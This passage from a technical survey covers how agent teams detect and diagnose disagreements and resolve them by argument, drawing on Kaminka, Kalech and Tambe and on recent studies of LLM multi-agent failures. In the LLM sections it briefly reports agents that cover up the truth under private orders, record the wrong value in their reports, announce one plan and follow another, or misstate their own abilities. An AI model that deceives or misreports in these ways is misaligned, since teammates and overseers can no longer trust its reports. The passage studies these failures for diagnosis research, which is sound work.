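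When the message reached neither attacker, the scout was right to raise an alarm but wrong about the attackers' plan, so it could not explain the disagreement correctly. It saw two helicopters that were not moving, which fitted both W and H. The two explanations were equally coherent, and the scout chose H at random. The alarm was still correct because neither plan was J, the scout's own plan. A monitor can detect a disagreement if it knows only that its teammates are not following its own plan, but it must know which plan they are following to find the conflicting beliefs.

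### Key agents

The scout did better than attacker 1 in the way-point case because it was watching agents whose behaviour gave their plans away. To define this property, let M(A, B/P) be the set of plans that A considers possible for B when B is in fact following P. B has observably different roles in P₁ and P₂ if, for every observer A,

M(A, B/P₁) ∩ M(A, B/P₂) = ∅

Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for a pair of plans if an observer can always tell from its actions which of the two plans it is following. The attackers are key agents for F and W, because they fly under F and land under W, but not for W and H, because they land under both.

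| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-flight-plan (F) | Fly | Flies |
| Wait-at-point (W) | Land | Flies |
| Ordered-halt (H) | Land | Lands |
| Join-scout (J) | Fly | Lands |

No two rows of this table are the same, so for any two plans either the attackers or the scout will behave differently, and every pair of plans has at least one key agent. Kaminka and Tambe prove that when this is true, and every member watches all the key agents and picks the most coherent hypothesis, detection is sound and complete, meaning that nobody raises a false alarm and at least one member notices whenever the team disagrees.

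The proof of completeness goes as follows:

1. Suppose that one member is following P and another is following Q. Let K be a key agent for P and Q.
2. K's behaviour cannot fit both plans. For example, if K should fly under P and land under Q, then whatever K is doing is wrong for one of them.
3. If it is wrong for P, the member following P notices. If it is wrong for Q, the member following Q notices.
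4. The member who notices cannot be K, because K's behaviour always fits K's own plan.

K might be following a third plan, R. Step 2 then requires the extra assumption that if an observer could mistake R for P, it could mistake P for R. Kaminka and Tambe use this assumption in their proof without stating it, and Kaminka and Bowling later wrote it into the definition.

The result is consistent with the theorem that no rule is both sound and complete, because that theorem applies to a single monitor. When every member monitors, the team has more information, since each member knows its own plan for certain and compares the key agents' behaviour with it.

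The guarantee is only that some member will notice the disagreement, and that member need not be the one who has gone wrong. When both attackers miss the way-point, only the scout notices. The scout then has to tell them, perhaps over the same broken radio. Kaminka and Tambe point out that a member who notices could adopt its teammate's plan without saying so, but they warn that two members might do this at the same time and swap plans.

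If a pair of plans has no key agent, two members could follow different plans while each believes that the other agrees. Designers can look for such pairs before the mission and have the members exchange messages whenever the team might split between the two plans. An agent can also make itself a key agent by announcing which plan it is following. Checking for key agents gives a team another way to decide when to send a message, alongside Tambe's calculation of the message's costs and benefits.

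### Larger teams

The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each of N agents could be following any of k plans, there are kᴺ combinations, and everyone agrees in only k of them. For ten pilots with four possible plans each, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and all ten pilots agree in only 4.

Kaminka and Bowling's YOYO algorithm avoids searching these combinations by tracking only the ways in which the team could be in agreement. RESL needs a copy of the plan hierarchy for each agent, but YOYO uses one copy for the whole team. Marking a plan in this copy as matching represents the hypothesis that everyone who is supposed to carry out that plan is doing so. For each observation, YOYO marks some plans as matching and others as not matching. If every plan that the team could be following has both marks, no single plan fits everyone, and YOYO reports a disagreement.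 A second tree lists the sub-teams, so that YOYO does not raise an alarm just because attackers and defenders have different plans.

For example, soccer players should follow a plan called "interrupt" when the referee stops the game and "play" when it resumes. Suppose a defender has heard the referee stop the game but sees a forward running towards the opponents' goal. The defender marks "interrupt" as matching and "play" as not matching based on their own plan, then marks the reverse based on the forward's behaviour. Each plan now has both marks, which shows that the team disagrees.

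Kaminka and Bowling compared YOYO with RESL on randomly generated problems with up to 3,000 agents. With 3,000 agents, RESL took between 400 and 650 seconds of computing time on average, except in a soccer test without any ambiguity, while YOYO took less than half a second. In the worst case, YOYO's running time grows in proportion to N × L², where N is the number of agents and L is the number of plans in the hierarchy, while RESL's can grow in proportion to Lᴺ. RESL cannot have checked every combination of plans in these tests, because even with just two possible plans per agent, the number of combinations for 3,000 agents has more than 900 digits.

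YOYO gains this speed by giving up information. With a single monitor, its detection is sound but not complete, meaning that the disagreements it reports are real but it can miss others. It also shows only that the team disagrees, so identifying the agents involved requires another method.

Members of a large team also cannot see everyone. Kaminka describes who watches whom as a network, and points out that it must at least be connected. A member that watches nobody and is watched by nobody can switch to the wrong plan without anyone noticing. A connected network would be enough if members could always be certain of the plans of those they watch. But plans can look alike, so the network must also include the right links to key agents.

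Kaminka proves that it is enough for a single monitor to watch the key agents. Watching the other agents too would reveal no more disagreements, because the monitor can always explain their behaviour by its own plan.

When every member watches for disagreement, the earlier theorem required each one to watch all the key agents. Kaminka and Bowling reduced this requirement. For each pair of plans that includes its own, a member who is not a key agent for that pair now needs to watch only one agent who is. The key agents for each pair must still all watch one another. In a team of 100 with only two plans to tell apart and ten key agents for them, the old rule required 90 × 10 + 10 × 9 = 990 links, while the new one requires 90 × 1 + 10 × 9 = 180.

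Even this condition is often not met. Kaminka reconstructed what the simulated soccer players could see in thousands of game situations. A player could typically see only two or three key agents, so the conditions for sound and complete detection without messages held in only about 5% of the situations. He conjectured, without proof, that it would be enough for the key agents to form a single connected network in which each one watches, or is watched by, another. That would raise the figure to more than 70%. Separate pairs would not be enough, because each pair could follow its own plan without anyone noticing.

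### Language-model agents that see only messages

Language-model agents often know only what other agents tell them, whereas a pilot can see whether its teammate has landed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations. Each agent ran in an isolated container with private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and sorted the failures into 20 kinds.

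Only some of these scenarios are evidence about teams, because in others the agents had reasons to mislead each other.

| The agents' interests | Scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Legal work (224), customer records (48), risk management (19), a growing company (83) | 374 |
| Partly shared | Software engineering (46), security incidents (10) | 56 |
| Opposed | Buying and selling (32), contract negotiation (26) | 58 |

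In these runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent refetching a document or returning to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. The researchers relied on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claims about how often each failure happens. Many agents had no access to the relevant documents, but they could still have asked for the evidence. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and newer models may check more.

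This finding covers the cooperative scenarios, one of which shows how an unchecked claim can cause a team to fail. The agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of them had internet access. When its browsing tool failed, that agent told the others it could not look anything up. It never tried the command line, which another agent used successfully in a different run. Nobody questioned the claim, and the team scored zero.

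An agent can become a key agent by announcing its state, but the announcement helps only if it is true, and the agent in the same example was wrong about its own abilities. Language-model agents may also announce a plan and then do something else, as the coding agents in CooperBench did. The pilots' method is less vulnerable to this because it relies on teammates' actions.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe agents that noticed a contradiction and did nothing effective about it. In a security incident, an analyst worked out which machine was compromised and told the lead agent that it had isolated the wrong one. The lead refused to change its decision. In its own report, the analyst described the right machine in the text but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine. The lead had private orders to cover up the truth, so this was not a team with a common goal. The researchers'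 other examples of this failure also come from scenarios with partly shared or opposed interests, so they are weak evidence about how teammates respond to contradictions.

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted contradictory facts in legal documents and tested whether language models would detect them. In some runs one agent read everything, and in others a lead agent had to delegate the reading to workers. Delegation raised the share of cases in which the system retrieved both contradictory claims from 50.2% to 68.7%, but lowered the share in which it detected the conflict from 16.2% to 13.2%. If a system must retrieve both claims to detect a conflict, single agents detected about a third of the conflicts they could have, and teams about a fifth.

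Zhang and colleagues note that facts the workers have found can get lost when they report to the lead. A helicopter pilot compares its own plan directly with its teammates' behaviour, but when workers report to a lead, each worker may hold only one of two conflicting claims, and the lead can compare them only if it receives both.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) reports that language-model teams can solve a task even when the information they share contains substantial errors, so a correct result does not prove that the agents' information was consistent. The paper proposes a procedure called ReGround, which searches for two agents whose claims conflict and then requests evidence for or against each claim from the remaining agents. This check does not use the team's existing shared notes, because they may be wrong. Like the pilots' program, ReGround separates finding a conflict from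 explaining it. Comparing pairs suits the paper's main test, in which a single agent has misleading information, but it could miss a contradiction that appears only when three agents' claims are combined, as with the robots at the blue door.

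## Diagnosing which beliefs conflict

Diagnosis means finding the conflicting beliefs that explain a disagreement the team has already detected. For example, an attacker that is still flying and sees its teammate on the ground can tell that they are following different team plans, but not yet why. The teammate may have detected the way-point or received an order to halt, and the two pilots would have a different conflict to resolve in each case.

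### Inferring beliefs from plans

Kaminka and Tambe's program infers a teammate's beliefs from the plan it seems to be following, without any messages. It uses two rules:

- A teammate that is carrying out a plan believes that the plan's termination conditions are false. Otherwise it would have stopped.
- A teammate that has just started a plan believes that the plan's selection conditions are true. Otherwise it could not have started.

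In the way-point case, attacker 1 has the faulty sensor and is still following fly-flight-plan. Attacker 2 has just landed, and we assume that attacker 1 correctly recognises its plan as wait-at-point. Attacker 1 then reasons as follows:

1. Fly-flight-plan ends when a pilot detects the way-point, sees the enemy or receives an order to halt. Attacker 1 knows that it believes none of these has happened, so B₁ = {¬WayPoint, ¬Enemy, ¬HaltOrder}.
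2. Wait-at-point starts when a pilot detects the way-point and ends when the scout's message arrives. Attacker 2 has started this plan and not ended it, so B₂ = {WayPoint, ¬ScoutMessage}.
3. Together, B₁ ∪ B₂ = {¬WayPoint, WayPoint, ¬Enemy, ¬HaltOrder, ¬ScoutMessage}.
4. Only WayPoint appears along with its negation, so the pilots disagree about whether they have reached the way-point.

The rule about selection conditions is reliable only at the moment the teammate switches plans. Suppose attacker 1 first looks at its teammate ten minutes after the landing. By then, attacker 2 may have changed its belief about its location, but it would still be waiting, because only the scout's message ends that plan. Kaminka and Tambe therefore assume that the program recognises a new plan as soon as it begins, and warn designers to check this assumption in other settings.

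Kalech and Kaminka, in *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams*, add that a teammate that has just left a plan believed the plan's termination conditions. An observer learns less from this when a plan can end in several ways. For example, fly-flight-plan has three termination conditions, and a pilot that leaves it may believe one, two or all three, giving seven possible combinations. If the pilot then starts wait-at-point, only the four combinations that include WayPoint remain.

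### A correct alarm with a wrong explanation

These inferences are only as reliable as the guess about the teammate's plan. In the lost-message case, when neither attacker received the scout's call, the scout correctly raised an alarm but guessed that the attackers were in ordered-halt when they were in wait-at-point.

The explanation depends on which of the two plans the attackers were following. In wait-at-point, they believe the scout has not called them, so the scout should call again. In ordered-halt, they believe headquarters has told them to land. If the attackers were in wait-at-point but the scout guessed ordered-halt, it would try to resolve a disagreement about an order that was never given. In Kaminka and Tambe's tests, the diagnosis failed every time the program had guessed the wrong plan.

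An agent that knows the order in which plans can follow one another can rule out some wrong guesses about which plan a teammate is executing. In Kalech and Kaminka's example, a scout sees an attacker flying, which is consistent with both fly-flight-plan and join-scout. If the attacker was in fly-flight-plan a moment ago, it must still be in that plan, because it can't reach join-scout without first landing to wait. Without such knowledge, the scout has to ask the attacker.

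### What counts as a diagnosis

As before, members disagree when a team plan is on one's active path but not on another's. Kalech and Kaminka explain such a disagreement with two further definitions:

- **Conflicting beliefs:** two different agents hold beliefs about the same proposition p, and one believes that p is true while the other believes that it is false.
- **Diagnosis:** a set of conflicting beliefs that accounts for the disagreement.

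In the way-point case, the diagnosis contains one pair: WayPoint is false for attacker 1 and true for attacker 2.

The definition of conflicting beliefs is rather narrow, since it covers only beliefs about the same proposition. The three robots at the blue door hold beliefs about three different propositions, so no two of their beliefs conflict by this definition, although the three can't all be true. Kalech and Kaminka acknowledge that their programs cannot follow a chain of inference from one belief to another.

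A diagnosis also does not establish which agents are right. Kalech and Kaminka (2008), in *Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, suggest counting each agent's conflicts, since an agent that contradicts many others is more likely to be wrong. If one robot believes the table has arrived and three believe it has not, the first has three conflicts and the others have one each. On a single yes-or-no question, this method amounts to a majority vote, which gives the wrong answer whenever most of the team has made the same mistake.

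### Reporting and querying

A team has to decide which agent will make the diagnosis and how that agent will learn what the others believe. The simplest way to share beliefs is reporting, in which every member sends the diagnosing agent all the beliefs attached to its active path. The diagnosing agent then only has to compare them.

With querying, the diagnosing agent works out what each teammate might believe and asks only about what remains uncertain. It lists the plans that fit the teammate's behaviour, derives a possible set of beliefs from each, and chooses the question that divides these sets most evenly. The measure of evenness is entropy:

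−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the sets that give a belief its i-th possible value. The possible values are true, false and "not mentioned".

Suppose there are four possible sets of beliefs. Belief a is true in three of them and not mentioned in the fourth, while belief b is true in two and not mentioned in the other two. Asking about a has an entropy of 0.81, and asking about b has an entropy of 1. The agent asks about b because either answer leaves two sets, whereas asking about a could leave three.

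Querying saves messages but requires much more computation. Each belief may be true or false, so 10 beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million.

The designer can choose the diagnosing agent in advance or let whichever agent detects the disagreement do the diagnosis. Kalech and Kaminka also propose choosing the agent that would need to ask the fewest questions. To identify that agent, every member simulates the reasoning of each teammate, including what that teammate would infer about the member itself. If all members see the same behaviour and use the same program, they choose the same agent without exchanging messages. A fixed numbering of the agents breaks ties.

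Suppose two attackers have landed and the scout has flown on because it missed the way-point. In a simplified version of the mission that omits ordered-halt, landing fits only one plan, so the scout knows what the attackers believe without asking. Flying ahead fits two plans, so an attacker would have to ask the scout one question. All three therefore choose the scout to make the diagnosis.

### Six methods compared

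Kalech and Kaminka combined these choices into six methods and ran each on about 33,000 failures in teams of 2 to 36 simulated pilots. The table shows one failure in a team of 20, in which eight attackers have detected the way-point and the other eleven attackers and the scout have not.

| Method | Who diagnoses | How they learn beliefs | Messages about beliefs | Messages raising the alarm | Longest runtime of any agent |
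|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Reporting | 912 | 380 | 2 ms |
| 2 | Everyone who detects the disagreement | Querying | 608 | 0 | 23 ms |
| 3 | One agent chosen in advance | Reporting | 46 | 380 | 2 ms |
| 4 | The agent with the fewest questions | Querying | 30 | 380 | 25 ms |
| 5 | One agent chosen in advance | Querying | 31 | 380 | 25 ms |
| 6 | The agent with the fewest questions | Reporting | 46 | 380 | 21 ms |

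Having a single agent do the diagnosis saves the most messages. In method 1, the pilots send each of 48 beliefs to 19 teammates, for a total of 912 messages. In method 2, all 20 pilots detect the disagreement, and each separately asks about 30 questions. In the worst case, the number of messages grows with the square of the team's size in these two methods, but only in proportion to its size in the other four.

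Runtime depends mainly on whether agents reason about each other's beliefs. Methods 1 and 3 avoid this reasoning and are about ten times as fast as the rest. Method 6 combines the disadvantages, because its agents reason about one another to choose who will diagnose the conflict but still report all their beliefs.

The averages over all the failures show the same pattern, but they leave out the messages that raise the alarm. Kalech and Kaminka call their effect negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If we include them, method 4 uses 410 messages and method 2 uses 608, so centralising saves about a third of the messages instead of 95%. Most of the 380 alarms are redundant, though, since each of the 20 pilots warns all 19 others. If one pilot's warning were enough, method 4 would use 49 messages.

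Assigning the diagnosis to the agent that would have to ask the fewest questions made little difference for the pilots, because their plan hierarchies were nearly identical. It helped in an artificial test in which one of four agents had many more beliefs than the rest. That agent made the diagnosis, so no other agent had to ask about its beliefs.

### Why one agent is enough

Distributing the work helped with detection because each pilot knows its own plan for certain, so every additional observer adds information. Observing requires no messages, and a member has to speak only if it notices something wrong.

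Diagnosing a conflict requires knowing what each agent believes. Behaviour often doesn't reveal this, so agents have to tell each other. If a second agent collects the same beliefs as the first, it doubles the messages without giving the team new information. It therefore makes sense for every agent to watch for conflicts, but for only one to ask the others about their beliefs.

A single diagnosing agent can fail, however, and its teammates may not be able to reach it. Kalech and Kaminka assume that communication works during the diagnosis even if it failed earlier. This assumption is reasonable for a radio that occasionally loses a message. But if an attacker's radio is broken, the others must again infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

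### Diagnosis from a model of coordination

In *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, Kalech and Kaminka (2005) describe a team by rules about which actions must or must not happen together. A concurrence rule requires two agents to take two particular actions at the same time or not at all. A mutual-exclusion rule forbids them to take two particular actions at the same time. They diagnose a failure by finding which agents are behaving abnormally, then tracing those agents' actions back to the sensor readings that led to them.

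In their example, each of six robots can do action 1 or action 2, and all of them are doing action 1. This breaks five rules, which concern robots 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 1 and 6, 2 and 3, and 2 and 5. At least one robot in each pair must be abnormal. A minimal diagnosis includes a robot from every pair and none that it could leave out, and there are three:

- {1, 2}
- {1, 3, 5}
- {2, 4, 6}

The smallest of these diagnoses is impossible, because one rule requires robot 1 to do action 2 exactly when robot 2 does action 1. The two robots are breaking this rule now, and they would still break it if both switched actions. Kalech and Kaminka therefore also define a stricter kind of diagnosis, in which the robots blamed must be able to satisfy all the rules by changing their actions. Only {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} meet this condition. Every robot in the team appears in one of these two diagnoses, and the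 robots' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Both kinds of diagnosis are NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for either would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Choosing robots so that every conflicting pair includes one of them is the vertex cover problem, in which we choose points on a graph so that every line has a chosen point at one end. Kalech and Kaminka translate diagnosis into vertex cover. To prove that diagnosis is hard, we also need the reverse translation:

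1. Take any graph and let each point be a robot.
2. Forbid robots joined by a line to do action 1 at the same time.
3. Let every robot do action 1. Every line is now a conflicting pair, so the smallest diagnosis is the smallest vertex cover.

The list of minimal diagnoses can also be very long. If a team has ten separate pairs of robots in conflict, either robot in each pair may be at fault, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal diagnoses.

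The stricter kind of diagnosis requires a set of actions that satisfies all the rules together. If robots have three possible actions and neighbours must not choose the same one, finding such a set is the same problem as colouring a map with three colours, which is also NP-hard. A simple search is still practical for small teams, because six robots have only 64 possible sets of suspects, but the number rises to more than a billion for thirty robots.

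### Sharing the search among robots

In *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms*, Kalech, Kaminka and colleagues had the robots carry out this search together. A CSP, or constraint satisfaction problem, is the task of choosing values that satisfy a set of rules. The researchers used real and simulated robot dogs that had to creep up on a mock alien.

The smallest team had a commander, a leader and two followers. The leader must not go when the commander says stop, and each follower must go exactly when the leader goes. Suppose the first follower wrongly sees the leader stop, and stops too, while the others carry on. Three arrangements would satisfy the rules:

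| Arrangement | Robots that depart from it |
|---|---|
| All four go | First follower |
| All four stop | Commander, leader, second follower |
| The commander says go and the others stop | Leader, second follower |

Each robot only has to announce which arrangements it departs from. The minimal diagnoses are then that either the first follower is wrong or both the leader and the second follower are. Kalech and colleagues list only the first two arrangements, so their second diagnosis also includes the commander, although their stated rules do not require this.

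The number of messages needed to find every arrangement grows exponentially with team size. If the rules never change, the robots can find them all before the mission. Otherwise, they can save time by stopping at the first arrangement they find. Kalech and colleagues tested two ways of doing so on 13 kinds of failure, in teams of 4, 7 and 10.

With asynchronous backtracking, each robot adjusts its choice to fit those of higher-ranking robots. This method always produced a diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong in 28% of experiments. With stochastic search, robots change their choices at random when this would break fewer rules. This method gave a wrong diagnosis in 46% of experiments and none in 33%. We can expect errors from both methods because the first arrangement they find may point to the wrong robots.

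Stochastic search is usually faster for problems of this kind, but here it was slower than backtracking. Kalech and colleagues explain that a team that has only just lost coordination is usually close to an arrangement that works. Backtracking finds that arrangement in a few steps, while a random search may move away from it.

### Diagnosis in large teams

Querying needed about 30 messages for a team of just under 20 pilots, and reporting about 70. For 150 pilots, the figures rise to about 160 and 460. In their 2008 paper, Kalech and Kaminka tried three ways of reducing the work:

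- **Behaviour querying:** ask each teammate which plan it is following before working out what it believes.
- **Shared beliefs:** find the propositions on which two agents both have a view, and ask only about those.
- **Grouping:** put agents with the same role and the same plan into one group, and question one representative of each.

For example, suppose seven agents have two roles. Three agents in the first role and two in the second are following one plan, and the remaining two are following another. This makes three groups, so the diagnosing agent compares three sets of beliefs instead of seven and applies the result to everyone.

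Grouping worked best in simulated teams of up to 150 pilots. The number of groups cannot exceed the number of roles multiplied by the number of plans, which for the pilots is 2 × 4 = 8, so runtime grew slowly as the team grew. Asking about shared beliefs, when used on its own, still took about as many messages as reporting, because nearly all the pilots' beliefs concerned the same few propositions.

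Grouping loses its advantage if there are too many groups. In artificial teams of up to 132 agents with eight roles and eight plans, there could be 64 groups, and reporting was faster than grouping. With nine roles and nine plans, even querying was faster than grouping.

Grouping also assumes that agents with the same role and plan have the same beliefs. This fails if two agents left the same plan for different reasons. Kalech and Kaminka think such cases are rare, and none occurred in their experiments. I would not rely on this assumption for language-model agents, which can choose the same next step for different reasons.

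All these methods compare agents two at a time. *Diagnosis of coordination failures* (2012) uses matrices to represent rules that involve more than two agents, so one rule can cover a whole group. This makes the model more realistic, and it was efficient for large teams in the paper's tests.

### Failures in language-model teams

Language-model agents seldom have plans that list selection and termination conditions, so observers usually cannot use Kaminka and Tambe's rules to infer their beliefs. Researchers mostly examine the written record of a failed run to find what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts such failures into 14 kinds. Its collection contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

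The 14 kinds fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares, based on just over 200 runs:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Faults in the specification of the task or system | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% |
| Faults in checking the result | 21.30% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists withholding information and ignoring a teammate's input under misalignment, and both can leave agents with different beliefs. But the category also includes drifting away from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, which an agent can do alone. The share for misalignment therefore does not measure conflicting beliefs.

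Cemri and colleagues listed the failures of agents that share a workspace and a program that directs them. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared this list with the failures they found among agents with private information. Some of the failures they found matched nothing on the list, such as an agent having a useful ability that its teammates never discover.

### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution is a related line of research on automatically identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error makes the team fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Naming the agent is usually easier because an agent may act many times in a run.

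The best-known test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which human experts labelled the agent and the step, as *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports these results for a language model that screens the record directly:

| Runs | Number | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
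| From a hand-built team | 58 | 53.45% | 18.97% |
| From automatically generated teams | 126 | 42.06% | 29.35% |

For the hand-built team, this means finding the right step in 11 of 58 runs. The paper's own method, which models how errors spread from one step to the next, had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared on both sets. Long records are harder because the decisive error may come long before any visible problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts answers within a few steps of the right one.

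Newer tests are much larger because researchers create the failures themselves. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the altered run only if the team then failed. *ReCast* (2026) points out that this gives the labels a causal basis. However, inserted errors can leave traces, and *BLADE* (2026) removed data that would have revealed where the errors were.

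A failure may also have no single cause. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), another collection, Aegis-Bench, contains 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs, about 2.6 per run. Pitre and colleagues allow several labels per failure because causes can interact. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of 289 runs that keeps several experts' judgments because the right attribution can be ambiguous.

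### Blaming an agent and finding a conflict

Failure attribution identifies an agent and a step, whereas Kalech and Kaminka's diagnosis identifies a proposition and the agents that disagree about it. In the case of the attacker with the faulty sensor, attribution should give "attacker 1, when it passed the way-point", while diagnosis gives "attackers 1 and 2 disagree about whether they have reached the way-point". The pilots can use the diagnosis during the flight, before anyone knows who is right, but someone has to know that attacker 1 was wrong to attribute the failure.

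If all three pilots miss the way-point, their beliefs do not conflict, so there is nothing to diagnose. There is still a mission failure to attribute, but a test that accepts only one agent as the answer requires singling out one of three pilots who made the same mistake.

Attribution is least suited to failures in which every agent acted sensibly on what it knew. In the CoAgent example, one agent listed the services it had to repair, and another then copied a service that was still faulty. Neither agent's step was clearly a mistake given what it had seen. Who&When Pro includes coordination errors, but its makers produced the failures in a way that leaves one responsible agent in each run. High scores on it would therefore be weak evidence of how well a method handles cases like this one.

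Kalech and Kaminka's model-based methods also identify agents, but the complete versions keep every minimal set of suspects. This seems better when the evidence can't distinguish between the sets, as with the six robots, because someone can then check the suspects' sensors before deciding whom to blame.

Language-model agents can also state their beliefs in a form that a program can check for contradictions. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with three agents that delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Their system translates an agent's beliefs into logic, finds a minimal set of statements that contradict one another, and explains the contradiction to the agent. The agent then has up to three attempts to correct it.

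The system checks each agent separately. Running the same search on a team's combined beliefs would naturally extend Kalech and Kaminka's diagnosis, and it could find the three-way contradiction at the blue door. The translation would be the weak point. Kostka and Chudziak found that vague wording limited the check even for one agent, and different agents may also use the same words for different things. Kostka and Chudziak's models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well translate more reliably.

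## Repairing a disagreement by negotiation

Suppose a team has traced a disagreement to one belief: a pilot believes p, and its teammate believes ¬p. The pilot now has three choices:

- **Adopt the teammate's belief without comment.** This takes no messages, but the pilot may be giving up a true belief for a false one. If both pilots do it at the same moment, they swap beliefs and still disagree.
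- **Argue.** The pilots can compare their evidence, which takes time and messages.
- **Carry on with its own belief.** This takes no messages either, but the pilots stay divided.

*Towards conflict resolution in agent teams via argumentation*, by Tambe and Jung, describes how CONSA, a program they built with help from Zhun Qiu, handles this decision. CONSA extends STEAM, whose pilots could not negotiate. Most earlier programs that argued with each other were designed for agents with separate interests, and their methods do not suit a team.

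### Why teammates should not bargain

In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) imagine robots on Mars, each built to maximise its own utility. One robot asks a second to dig for a mineral, and the second refuses. The first can threaten to break the second robot's antenna, or promise to help it move its equipment the next day.

The robot that receives a threat has to consider whether losing its antenna would be worse than digging. It also has to judge whether the other robot would carry out the threat, since doing so usually leaves the threatening robot worse off. The threat is credible if the other robot wants the mineral enough, needs to protect its reputation, or has already arranged the punishment.

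Another of their examples shows that a threat can make one side give in without convincing it that the other side's claim is true. A union wants a wage increase. The management says that it can't afford one and threatens to lay off workers if the union asks again. The union believes the threat and cares more about jobs than wages, so it drops the request. It may still want the increase, and it hasn't learned whether the company could afford it.

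If one of the robots carrying the table threatened another, it might likewise get its teammate to put the table down, but neither a threat nor a promised reward is evidence that the table has arrived. Carrying out a threat also harms the team. Tambe and Jung point out that a robot that breaks its teammate's camera lens must then work with a teammate that has no lens. Kraus and colleagues themselves say that threats seem inappropriate among cooperative agents.

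Some of their other arguments would work in a team. In one example, a robot refuses to survey some ground because hot pockets might damage its circuits. Another replies that the first robot recently withstood much higher temperatures. This is a reason to believe that the survey is safe, whatever the two robots' interests are. Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, call arguments that explain or justify a belief "explanatory" and distinguish them from threats and rewards. Teammates who disagree about facts need explanatory arguments.

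### What an argument contains

CONSA takes the structure of its arguments from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose a simulated soccer player wants to convince its teammates that the ball is a threat:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the agent wants the others to accept | The ball is a threat |
| Data | The facts it starts from | The ball is 30 metres from our goal |
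| Warrant | The rule that leads from the data to the claim | A ball within 35 metres of our goal is very likely a threat |
| Qualification | How strongly the data and warrant support the claim | High, medium or low |

The data can be a claim that needs its own support. For example, the player may believe the ball is 30 metres away because it can see the ball beside a particular marker. An argument can therefore form a tree, and CONSA works out the strength of each claim from the claims below it.

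The claims at the bottom of the tree get their strength from CONSA's rules of evidence instead. One rule gives high strength to a member's assertion about its own role or capability, such as a pilot's assertion about whether it has done its own part.

Toulmin's full scheme also includes backing and rebuttals, which *GroundWork* (2026) illustrates with a debate over protected bike lanes. The claim is that a city should build them, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. Backing, such as transport safety studies, supports the warrant. A rebuttal challenges or limits the claim.

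CONSA leaves out backing and rebuttals. This does little harm when all the agents get the same rules from one designer. But if one player thought only a ball within 20 metres was a threat, the players would have no way to argue about which distance was right. *SMADE-IE* (2026) describes language-model agents that use both when they argue over how to classify a name such as "Amazon".

### Two kinds of conflict

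CONSA distinguishes two kinds of conflict, which it detects differently:

- **Conflicts over a team plan:** members have different beliefs about whether to start or end it. An agent detects such a conflict when it evaluates a teammate's proposal to start or end the plan.
- **Conflicts between roles:** members agree on the team plan, but one member's individual actions interfere with another's role. An agent detects this when a teammate breaks a condition attached to the role, such as keeping at least one kilometre away while firing.

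A conflict over a team plan involves everyone carrying out the plan, while a conflict between roles involves only the agent that detects it and the one that caused it. Conflicts between roles need not involve contradictory beliefs. For example, two pilots may both know exactly how far apart they are and still have conflicting roles.

### Making the repair a joint goal

An agent that detects a conflict first considers whether it is worth resolving together. If so, the members go through three stages:

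1. **Opening:** the agent asks those involved to adopt a new team plan, which is to resolve the conflict. They begin only once they have agreed that there is a conflict and that they are free to deal with it.
2. **Argument:** any member may make a proposal with reasons. The others accept it or reply with proposals of their own.
3. **Closing:** the team plan ends when the members accept a proposal, or when they find that the conflict is impossible to resolve or no longer matters.

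Because resolving the conflict is a team plan, STEAM's usual rules apply to it, including the duty to inform, so no member may leave the argument silently. If one of two arguing pilots sees enemy vehicles approaching, it should stop arguing and tell the other why, so that the other does not wait for a reply or mistake the silence for consent.

The members can have this joint goal even though they disagree about p, because they only need to agree that they have a conflict and want to resolve it. But they could disagree about whether the conflict exists. STEAM's starting protocol is meant to reveal this second disagreement before they argue about p, but it cannot convince a member that insists there is nothing to discuss.

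### How an agent evaluates a proposal

When an agent receives a proposal, it evaluates the whole tree of claims:

1. It looks for claims that contradict its own beliefs.
2. If it finds any, it compares the strength of each claim with that of its own contrary belief, and rejects the claim if its own belief is stronger.
3. It looks for claims that it shares. If it has better support for a shared claim, it accepts the claim and offers that support.
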